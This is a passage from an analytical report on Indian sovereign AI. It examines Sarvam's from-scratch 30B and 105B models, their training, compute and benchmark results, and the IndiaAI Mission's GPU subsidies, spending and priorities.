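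Indian developers can fix many of these problems without training a large model from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon, whose developers extended an existing tokenizer and cut its average fertility in eight Indian languages from 3.55 to 2.18. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English documents into all 22 official languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens, and continued training existing models on a mix of this and natural Indian text. The models' knowledge and reasoning improved over versions that had used only the public Indian collections. Translation cannot supply the recipe for *hari ba*, though, because no English document contains it, so somebody has to collect it from people in Jharkhand.

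An Indian company can change the tokenizer and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, but only OpenAI can decide whether to improve GPT's Santali, and Santali speakers are a small market. This is a reason to want models that Indians can alter, including Google's Gemma as well as Sarvam's models.

Sarvam's results do not prove that training from scratch is a mistake. Google has far more computing power and experience, and a fair test would need two models of equal size and budget, one trained from scratch and one adapted from an existing model. But Gemma 4, which Google built for the whole world, beats both of Sarvam's models in Indian languages, and anyone who argues that India must start from scratch to serve those languages has to explain why. The case for starting from scratch is stronger in speech, where models are small enough for a university group to train. Pulikodan and colleagues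 trained theirs from scratch on public recordings.

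## What has Sarvam built, and how does it compare with the best models?

Sarvam has trained two large language models from scratch in India. On the company's own tests, the larger, Sarvam 105B, performed about as well as mid-priced American and Chinese models from mid-2025. Outside testers ranked it lower, behind several open-weight models of its size and far behind the best models. It's still an achievement, because Sarvam trained it with roughly one 700th of the computing power used in the largest known training run.

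### From borrowed models to its own

Sarvam built its first language model, OpenHathi, by giving a foreign model, Meta's Llama 2, extra training in Hindi. It released OpenHathi in December 2023, the same month it announced $41 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. In October 2024 it released Sarvam-1, which it had trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens, but that model had only 2 billion parameters.

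For its next model, Sarvam-M, Sarvam returned to building on a foreign model. Sarvam-M was released on 23 May 2025 and uses the Mistral Small architecture (NVIDIA, 2025). Two days later Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that it had only 23 downloads and called the launch embarrassing. He compared it with a model by two Korean students that had about 200,000 downloads in a month.

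Two days of downloads are a poor measure of a model. The objection to using Mistral's model as the base was more serious, because a month earlier the government had picked Sarvam to build a sovereign Indian model. Sarvam could reply that its extra training had raised the Mistral model's scores on Indian-language tests by about 20 per cent on average, which is useful regardless of who made the base model.

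Sarvam answered the objection at the February 2026 summit with Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, both trained from scratch. It published the models' parameters in early March under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its paid service.

### How the models work

Both new models use a design called a mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and in an ordinary model every token passes through all the parameters in every layer. In Sarvam 105B, most of each layer consists of 128 small networks called experts. Another small trained network, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One additional expert processes every token. The layer then adds up the nine outputs, giving more weight to the experts the router scored highly, and passes the result to the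 next layer.

When the farmer asks about her onions, the tokens for "onion" and "rain" may therefore go through different experts, and the choice of experts changes from layer to layer. Training determines what each expert does, and they don't specialise in subjects such as farming or law in any way a person would easily recognise.

Sarvam 105B uses 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token, according to its model card, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. It therefore needs about as much computation to produce an answer as an ordinary model a tenth of its size. But it still needs enough memory to hold all 105 billion parameters, because its router could pick any of them. Sarvam 30B uses 2.4 billion parameters per token.

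A well-known weakness of this design is that the router may favour a few experts early in training. Those experts then learn faster and receive still more tokens, while the others learn almost nothing. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two precautions. The router scores each expert separately rather than dividing a fixed total among them, and a correction sends more tokens to experts that have had too few.

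### How Sarvam trained them

In the first stage, pre-training, Sarvam 105B learned to predict the next token in 12 trillion tokens of text, and the smaller model in 16 trillion. The text covered code, web pages, specialist knowledge, mathematics and many languages, with a substantial share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Near the end of this stage, Sarvam trained the models on longer documents so that the larger can process 128,000 tokens at once (about a 300-page book) and the smaller about half that.

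If 10 to 20 per cent of Sarvam 105B's training data is Indian material, the range Raghavan gives, that would be 1.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. The main public collection of Hindi web text has only about 11 billion words. Unless Raghavan was counting a lot of English written in India, most of the Indian material must be translated, machine-written or repeated. Sarvam AI says it invested heavily in synthetic data of every kind.

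In the second stage, the models learned from examples of good answers. Sarvam found that most public collections of prompts were easy and repetitive, so it wrote harder prompts, and it produced all the answers in-house. It also recorded software agents working in simulated settings and on real code to teach the models to use tools over many steps. It added risks specific to India to the safety training and wrote a specification of how the models should behave, which it says was inspired by those frontier companies have published.

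The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program or a marking scheme grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them, but it can learn a lot if three succeed. Sarvam therefore removed problems that were too easy or too hard, and had the model make extra attempts at those it solved some of the time.

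None of this was new in 2026, and Sarvam says where it borrowed. But to produce a usable model, a team has to get every stage working on thousands of GPUs, and few teams outside the United States and China have done so at this size. Sarvam's models are good evidence for Raghavan's claim that a small Indian team could learn the craft. In November the company also said it was releasing training and inference recipes, which other Indian engineers may learn from.

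### The compute gap

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of individual additions and multiplications. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters each token uses by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Sarvam 105B, this gives 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion, or 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

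The table compares the Sarvam estimate with figures for some well-known models. The Grok 4 figure is from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, and the others use the same formula as the Sarvam estimate.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B (2026) | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
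| Sarvam 105B (2026) | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| OpenAI GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51 |
| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 670 |

The last ratio is somewhat too high, because the formula leaves out Sarvam's reinforcement learning, while xAI used a lot of compute on that stage for Grok 4. But Grok 4 is only the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their figures, and their late-2026 models may well have used more compute. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, a threshold 135 times the compute used to train Sarvam 105B.

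Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a 670-fold gap equals about four years of growth. But Sarvam 105B is far better than any model that existed four years before Grok 4, because methods and data have improved. Most of those improvements came from elsewhere and were free to copy, which supports Raghavan's view that technical leads fade.

Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*, reported that the government subsidised 4,096 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Sarvam, and that this access ended in March 2026. If those GPUs ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, which is plausible for this kind of model, they would have finished pre-training Sarvam 105B in about a week and Sarvam 30B in a little over two days. So either most of Sarvam's computing time went on experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and failed runs, or the full set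 of GPUs was available for only part of the period. At the same rate, the GPUs would take 13 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Sarvam's own scores

Sarvam published results for its larger model beside several foreign ones. The table gives five of the tests, with scores in per cent.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
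|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 70.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 61.9 | 80.2 | 55.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 48.9 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| Tau2 (customer service with software tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 49.7 | 65.9 | 64.0 |

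Sarvam 105B came first in customer service, was competitive in mathematics and came last at repairing real software. Sarvam sells voice agents, so the customer-service result suits its business. The software result is more worrying for India, because the country's technology industry makes its money by maintaining other people's code.

Every foreign model in the table came out between April and August 2025. Sarvam AI acknowledged this, calling the larger ones "previous-generation" models and arguing that the newest models were built with far bigger computing clusters and budgets. That is a fair way to judge Sarvam's engineers, but a customer choosing a model in March 2026 had no reason to leave the newest ones out of the comparison.

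The smaller model, Sarvam 30B, had mixed results against others of its size. It came second of eight on LiveCodeBench, but scored 66.5 per cent on graduate-level science, behind four of the five other reasoning models. The text of Sarvam's report gives its AIME 2025 score as 88.3, which is the larger model's score, while the table gives 80.0. The copying error is minor, but it is a reminder that Sarvam evaluated its own models.

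Sarvam reported that Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of comparisons in its test of Indian languages. It used Google's Gemini 3 to judge the comparisons and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers.

### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, was less impressed. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests into one score. In April, its *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave the larger model 18 and the smaller one 12. Sarvam-M had scored 8, so Sarvam had improved a great deal in under a year.

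Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index in February with a score of 57, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 53, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The Chinese model GLM-5 scored 50. Models closer in size to Sarvam's also scored higher.

| About 100 billion parameters | Index | About 30 billion parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
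| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.ai) | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 (Mistral AI) | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 (NVIDIA) | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 23 | Qwen3 30B (Alibaba) | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect) | 22 | Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 17 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **18** | **Sarvam 30B** | **12** |

Artificial Analysis added that the four larger rivals all use more parameters per token than Sarvam 105B, which would partly explain Sarvam's lower score. The claim about parameters is wrong for GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI says it uses 5.1 billion per token, half as many as Sarvam 105B, yet it scored almost twice as high.

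The ranking is hard to reconcile with Sarvam's tables, where its model beats GLM-4.5-Air in mathematics, science, programming puzzles and customer service. Part of the explanation is that the index and Sarvam used different tests. On a set of hard tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5 per cent. Sarvam's reinforcement learning relied heavily on problems with answers that a program can check, which is good preparation for competition mathematics. Perhaps the skill carried over less well to longer and messier work. The index did confirm one of Sarvam's strengths, since its model beat both GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on the tests of work as an agent.

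For the advice line, the most important result comes from the index's test of knowledge, because a farmer who asks which spray to use is better off getting no answer than a wrong one. The test adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, Sarvam 105B scored −60, meaning it got 60 more answers wrong than right per 100 questions, and Sarvam 30B scored −72. Many models score below zero because the questions are deliberately obscure, but Sarvam's models guessed far more often than their peers when they could have declined to answer.

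Sarvam 105B trailed foreign models in the outside tests in Indian languages as well as on the Artificial Analysis index. A defender of Sarvam could object that the index is a poor measure of an Indian model because it tests mostly in English, but that objection doesn't apply to the Indian-language tests.

Few tests compare Sarvam with the strongest models of late 2026, which are now measured on harder tests for which Sarvam has not reported scores. The closest to a direct comparison is with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. According to LLM Stats' *Kimi K2.5 vs Sarvam-105B Comparison*, Kimi scored 87.6 per cent on graduate-level science against Sarvam's 78.7, and 74.9 against 49.5 on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the Intelligence Index with 53 each. Their scores are lower than Gemini's 57 in February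 only because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns against comparing scores across versions for this reason. Sarvam's score of 18 is comparable with the February scores, not the September ones.

### The November upgrade

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new parameters for the larger model under the name Sarvam-105B-1711. The size and design are unchanged, and the company's documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, still lists 12 trillion tokens of pre-training, so the changes probably came from the later stages of training.

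Sarvam's upgraded model averaged 73.9 over eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6, and its Indian-language score rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, a Taiwanese news report. On the same eight tests, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3, according to Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. The figures come from Sarvam's internal testing, according to the model card, though they reached the press partly through an enthusiast's post on X.

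The models used for comparison are current, which is an improvement on February. They are also the cheapest that Google and OpenAI sell, and Sarvam places the new version in the "Flash-Lite" class. If the scores are reliable, Sarvam has caught up with the foreign models that an Indian call centre would consider buying. It's no closer to the ones that find flaws in banking software. The large rise in the Indian-language score also seems inconsistent with the 90 per cent win rate that the company reported for the earlier version. Sarvam evidently used a different test, and its progress is hard to follow when the tests keep changing.

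The price claim is easier to check, though the reports mixed up two figures. Sarvam charges ₹10 per million tokens read and ₹25 per million written. Kanchwala repeated a conversion of ₹25 to $0.15, but ₹25 is about $0.28. The $0.15 is a blended price, ₹13.75, which assumes three tokens read for each one written. Comparing it with $0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is fair only if the $0.85 is also a blended price. Sarvam says its current rates are introductory and end on 31 December 2026.

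The new version is also cheap to run privately. Sarvam offers a copy that stores most parameters in four bits each instead of the usual 16, which shrinks the model to 65 gigabytes, small enough to fit on one NVIDIA workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The bank in Mumbai that kept a backup on eight GPUs could try this model on one, though one card might not be able to handle 10,000 complaints a day.

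### The trillion-parameter plan

When Sarvam launched its models in February, Kumar told reporters, "We don't want to do the scaling mindlessly," according to *Sarvam new AI models launch*. Five months later, on 30 July, the company announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, which it would train from scratch in India and price at a fifth of what global rivals charge, Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

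Sarvam gave itself six months to build the model, which it said would compete with the world's leading models in programming, cybersecurity and scientific research, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026). The company argued that India should produce the tokens it consumes, so that it doesn't give foreign companies both its money and its data. Raghavan made the same argument in Bengaluru in November. Sarvam also said it would open an American office to attract AI researchers of Indian origin.

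The deadline is the end of January 2027. In late November, Sarvam's documentation still listed the 105B model as its flagship. Kumar promised further releases for the following two weeks, but these were in vision, speech and small models for phones and other devices.

A trillion-parameter model is less daunting to train than it sounds, because a mixture of experts can use only a few of its parameters at a time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as Sarvam 105B. Pre-training such a model on 4,096 H100s at 30 per cent of peak speed would take about a month. At $2 an hour for each GPU, it would cost around $5.6 million, excluding experiments, reinforcement learning and salaries.

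Sarvam can afford that, so it could plausibly deliver a trillion-parameter model on time or a few months late. Competing with the leading models would be harder. A model built with Kimi K2's recipe would use less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, and Kimi K2 was already 18 months old by Sarvam's deadline. Sarvam 105B's results on real software also suggest that the company has most to learn in programming and cybersecurity, two of the three fields it named. GPT-OSS-120B does better than Sarvam 105B at nearly the same size, so adding parameters won't fix that by itself.

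### Customers and money

Sarvam makes its money from products built on its models. Samvaad runs voice agents like the ones that called farmers for the agriculture ministry. Indus is an assistant for the public, with a version for office work. In November the company added Prism, a model built on Sarvam 105B that makes business decisions in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. That is fast enough to screen a card payment. Customers can run Prism on their own machines. Sarvam mainly targets banks and government departments, which worry about where their data goes. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, says Sarvam's strategy is to make localisation and deployment part of the product.

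In October 2026 Sarvam also reached an agreement with India's armed forces. A military has better reasons than most customers to accept a weaker model. It can't send secrets to a foreign company's servers, and a foreign supplier may restrict how the military uses its model, as Anthropic did with the American military earlier in the year. An open-weight model from abroad would in principle solve both problems, but many of the best ones are Chinese, and Indian officers may not want to rely on those.

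Developers have shown less interest in the models themselves. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), the model's page on the government portal AIKosh, showed 764 downloads in December, nine months after release. That count is a poor measure of the company's sales, because one download can serve thousands of people and most customers use Sarvam's own service. But it suggests that few Indian companies are building on Sarvam's parameters, which would undercut the hope that one national model will support a whole industry.

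Sarvam's Series B round, led by HCLTech in June, raised $234 million of a planned $300 million and valued the company at $1.5 billion. The amount raised is large for an Indian AI company but very small by the standards of its foreign rivals. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, at $35 billion, about 150 times what Sarvam raised in the round. HCLTech also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its investment in Sarvam looks more like a hedge than a bet against them.

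Selling tokens won't close the gap. To take in $234 million a year at its blended price, Sarvam would have to process about 1,500 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times what 100 million Indians would type into ChatGPT in a year by the earlier estimate. Voice agents and software for banks should bring in more per customer. In November Sarvam hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) described the appointment as a sign that the company was shifting its priorities from research towards sales.

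## What is the Indian government paying for?

The IndiaAI Mission has so far paid mainly for GPU time. About 83 per cent of the GPU subsidy it has promised goes to a small group of foundation-model builders, including Sarvam. A consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay appears to get several times as much as Sarvam.

### A five-year budget, slowly spent

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.15 billion) and a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, according to *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA. The money is meant to last five years. In December 2024 the government told parliament how it would divide 99 per cent of it among seven "pillars".

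| Pillar | ₹ crore | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre, which supports foundation models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Finance for startups | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 883 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 200 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

The mission has spent much less than its budget implies. It spent ₹19 crore in the year to March 2025, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the mission spends both amounts in full, it will have used less than a fifth of its total budget in three years. That three-year total would be about $200 million, less than Sarvam alone raised from investors in June.

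### What a GPU-hour costs

Private companies, not the mission, buy or lease most of these GPUs, put them in Indian data centres and bid to rent them out by the hour. The suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta, E2E Networks and NxtGen. After three rounds of bidding, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU-hour, and about ₹140 for NVIDIA's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

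The mission then pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill, according to the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025). Taking 40 per cent off ₹115 an hour leaves ₹69, close to the ₹65 that officials usually quote.

Suppose a university group needs eight H100s for 30 days to improve a Marathi speech model. That is 5,760 GPU-hours, which cost ₹8.06 lakh (₹806,000) at ₹140 each. The mission can pay ₹3.23 lakh, and the group pays the other ₹4.84 lakh, or about $5,400. The same work would cost about $11,500 at the rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier for the bank in Mumbai.

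To qualify, researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers cited at least five times each, or an equivalent record, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). The portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours once a month and sends larger ones to a committee. The speech group's request would be just too large for automatic approval, so the group might do better to ask for 26 days.

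Business Standard (2026) reported that users have also complained about reliability, a seven-day limit on leases, and the number of GPUs that suit inference better than training. Under a seven-day limit, the group would have to save its model and restart at least four times in the month, which is a nuisance with eight GPUs but a serious obstacle for anyone training a large model on hundreds.

### How the government chose the model builders

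Foundation-model builders apply separately. The government called for proposals in early 2025 and had received 506 by 30 April, according to NeGD (2025). It chose Sarvam on 26 April and soon added three more companies, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. By early 2026 it had chosen twelve organisations, according to PIB, the government's press office. The other eight were BharatGen (the consortium led by IIT Bombay), Avataar AI, Zenteiq, Genloop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and a laboratory at the IT company Tech Mahindra.

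The number has since grown to 20 proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026), which reports a minister's answer to parliament on 6 August. Applicants keep the intellectual property in what they build. Besides Sarvam's models, the minister listed a speech-to-speech model from Gnani AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI.

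BharatGen gets the most government support. *From Proposals to Products*, an assessment by the Delhi think tank IMPRI, puts the amount at between ₹900 crore and ₹988.6 crore, about four times Sarvam's. This weakens any suspicion that the government designed the mission around Sarvam. BharatGen has much less to sell than Sarvam and gets far less press attention.

### Who gets the subsidy

The Indian news site ThePrint analysed 304 approvals of computing subsidies up to 8 October 2026. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, a November opinion article by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, reports the results. The last row of the table is the total of ₹1,275 crore minus the other rows.

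| Recipient | Committed subsidy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model builders | ₹1,058 crore | 83% |
| Government departments and state-owned companies | about ₹159 crore | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | ₹10.1 crore | 0.8% |
| Everyone else, presumably other startups and small companies | about ₹47 crore | 3.7% |

These amounts are commitments rather than payments. They also don't quite match the figures for individual builders, since the support for BharatGen and Sarvam adds up to more than ₹1,058 crore. Part of BharatGen's support may be cash, or some of it may not yet be approved on the portal.

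Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that subsidising a few champions cannot create an industry. They want many companies to experiment, fail and try again, at every layer from chips to security products, and they think committees hand out too much of the computing power. Raghavan wants a handful of national champions, and the mission so far looks more like his plan.

The government usually replies by citing the number of projects. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told parliament in March 2026 that the mission had approved 190: 78 for government bodies, 76 for startups and small companies, and 36 for academics, researchers and students. That last group has almost a fifth of the projects but a tiny share of the money.

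Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs and a student's project may need one. But awards as small as the ₹18 that some researchers received are hard to defend. A GPU costs ₹115 an hour and the mission pays 40 per cent, so ₹18 subsidises about 23 minutes on one GPU.

The entry rules seem to be why so little of the subsidy goes to researchers and students. A talented 22-year-old with no publications fails the h-index test for researchers, and students and startups have to apply under other categories with their own paperwork. Spending on model builders doesn't explain it, because the government could double the subsidy for researchers and students by moving less than 1 per cent of the builders' subsidy.

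### Sarvam's support and the state's stake

In 2025 the government's subsidy to Sarvam was ₹98.68 crore, or 40 per cent of the ₹246.71 crore bill for 4,096 H100 GPUs supplied by Yotta, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. On 21 February 2026, the day after Raghavan's summit keynote, PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* put the support at ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole bill.

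The government most likely raised the subsidy. A person familiar with the scheme said it would cover 100 per cent of computing costs for foundation-model builders and 40 per cent for other users, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. But in February 2026 the Press Information Bureau described support for "up to 25% of compute costs" through a mix of grants and equity. The government has not published an account that reconciles the three percentages, so outsiders can't be sure how much of Sarvam's bill the public paid.

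At ₹140 per GPU per hour, ₹246.71 crore pays for 4,096 GPUs for about six months. Pre-training both of Sarvam's models would have taken only about ten days of that. If Sarvam had the GPUs for the full six months, most of the public money went on experiments and later training, through which engineers learn how to build models. That fits Raghavan's argument about understanding the technology.

The government may get shares in Sarvam in return for its support. Around the time of Sarvam's funding round in June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reported that the government planned to take 1 to 2 per cent of the company through convertible instruments tied to the computing support. A convertible instrument starts out much like a loan and later turns into shares, usually at a price based on a funding round. If all of Sarvam's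 support, worth about $27 million, became shares at the round's $1.5 billion valuation, the government would own 1.8 per cent, near the top of the planned range.

A stake that small would give taxpayers a small share of the profit if Sarvam succeeds, and almost no control over the company. It would also make the government a shareholder in a company it already funds and buys from. The authority that runs Aadhaar, where Raghavan used to work, is a Sarvam customer. Odisha is planning a 50-megawatt AI data centre with the company, and Tamil Nadu is planning a 20-megawatt one. PIB mentions all three partnerships in its note but gives no costs for them, so Sarvam's total public support may be larger than the mission's share.

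In November, people on social media asked whether Sarvam had used its subsidy for Token Factory, which offers Chinese open-weight models among others. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reported Kumar's reply that the service runs on GPUs the company obtained privately and that the subsidy went into training Sarvam 105B. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported that the government also denied any misuse two days later, saying its help was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate. Sarvam's subsidised access reportedly ended in March, eight months before Token Factory opened, which supports both accounts.

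### How much computing power this is

By August 2026 the mission had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to the minister's answer to parliament. That equals about 1,060 GPUs running nonstop for a year.

That total is almost certainly too low to cover everything the mission has subsidised. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs would use it up in 95 days. At ₹140 an hour, the ₹1,275 crore of subsidy committed by October would buy about 91 million hours, or 10,400 GPUs for a year. That is almost ten times the official total, so perhaps the total leaves out the large model builders or has a misplaced decimal point. If it is a mistake, the government has repeated it, because *IndiaAI Mission* (ANI, 2026) reported the same number from an answer to parliament on 22 July.

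The mission's suppliers had committed 38,231 GPUs by March 2026, nearly four times the cabinet's target, but leading laboratories have far more. Sam Altman said in July 2025 that OpenAI would bring well over a million online by the end of that year, more than 25 times the mission's total. Elon Musk said the same month that xAI was using 230,000 to train Grok. Both companies have probably added many since.

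The government made a more flattering comparison in March 2025, when PIB wrote that the 18,693 GPUs then planned were nearly nine times what DeepSeek had and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT ran on. DeepSeek had reported how many GPUs it used to train one model (2,048), not how many it had in total. The ChatGPT comparison implies about 28,000 GPUs, which cannot have been close, since Altman spoke of a million four months later.

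Even all 38,231 GPUs could not easily train one model together, because they belong to 14 or 15 companies and include several kinds of chip, from H100s to Intel's cheaper Gaudi 2. GPUs that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, so engineers want identical chips in one building with very fast links between them. A company can train a model of Sarvam's size on what Yotta supplied, but no supplier in the scheme is known to have a cluster close in size to xAI's.

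### Idle GPUs

Much of the mission's GPU capacity goes unused, which critics who call the mission too small have to explain. The Takshashila Institution found that in February 2026 the portal had just over 300 users and only 15,114 GPUs in use, and suggested that bureaucratic delays might be the cause. In October a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

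The government is likely to encourage suppliers to rent their spare GPUs to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates, so that the suppliers stay profitable until Indian demand grows. It has also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs. Until now, suppliers lost money when nobody rented their chips. In the new round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to startups, researchers and others as they apply.

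If the government buys every hour of the five years, it will be buying 438 million GPU-hours. At the earlier average of ₹115 an hour, they would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire budget for computing power. Long contracts should be cheaper than hourly rents, and users will pay part of the cost. But even at ₹57 an hour, the official's example price for the Gaudi 2, the bill would be around ₹2,500 crore. The public would also bear the risk that the chips sit idle or become outdated.

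Low demand and poor access have so far been bigger problems for the mission than a lack of GPUs. Some of the idle chips may be the kind users complained about, which are good for running models but slow at training them. If so, they could still run the models for services such as an advice line for farmers, and the government could create that demand by paying for more such services.

### Computing power or data

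*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that the mission should spend less on computing power and more on data. Computing gets cheaper every year because large companies around the world compete to supply it, and they would do so without Indian subsidies. Nobody abroad has the same incentive to record India's hundreds of languages. The budget does favor computing power, which gets almost 23 times as much money as datasets.

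The high error rates of speech systems outside the official languages are a reason to spend more public money on recording projects such as Vaani. The recordings would help every company that builds for Indians, including foreign ones, while a GPU grant helps only its recipient unless the recipient publishes the model.

Until the new bidding round, the mission was mostly helping users rent GPUs, and suppliers bore most of the loss as the chips aged, so Sahdev goes too far in describing it as a buyer of GPUs that will soon be obsolete. Waiting for cheaper GPUs also means starting later. A team that trains its first large model in 2029 will pay less for each calculation, but it will have three years less experience than a team that started in 2026.

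AIKosh, the government's portal for data and models, had more than 5,500 datasets and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, according to PIB. The government also pays for language data through the Bhashini translation programme, outside the mission's budget. Neither fully answers the criticism. AIKosh averages fewer than five downloads per dataset, which suggests that many of the datasets are of little use for training models.

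### A larger fund?

The Economic Times reported in September 2026 on a proposed fund of ₹20,000 crore (about $2.2 billion) for frontier AI and computing power. The fund would be nearly twice the mission's five-year budget, but only about 6 per cent of the estimated cost of Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in Indiana.

The fund is separate from the government's Research, Development and Innovation scheme, which has its own ₹20,000 crore budget for 2026–27. That scheme offers cheap long-term loans and some equity for technologies from clean energy to biotechnology, and AI companies can apply. Its record is a reason to be cautious about large announcements. The government also budgeted ₹20,000 crore for it in 2025–26, then cut the figure to ₹3,000 crore, according to Takshashila Institution.

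The proposed AI fund came too late for the 2026–27 budget. The next budget, due in February 2027, is the first that could fund it.

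## Is Indian AI independent if it runs on foreign chips and foreign models?

On 17 November 2026 Raghavan told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India risked becoming a digital colony by renting its AI from abroad. The same day, as Business Standard noted, Sarvam announced Token Factory, which rents out other companies' models as well as its own. Most of those models are Chinese, but they run on GPUs in India. Nobody in China can switch off a copy on an Indian machine, which gives customers real protection. But India still depends on Chinese laboratories for the next version and on American companies for the chips.

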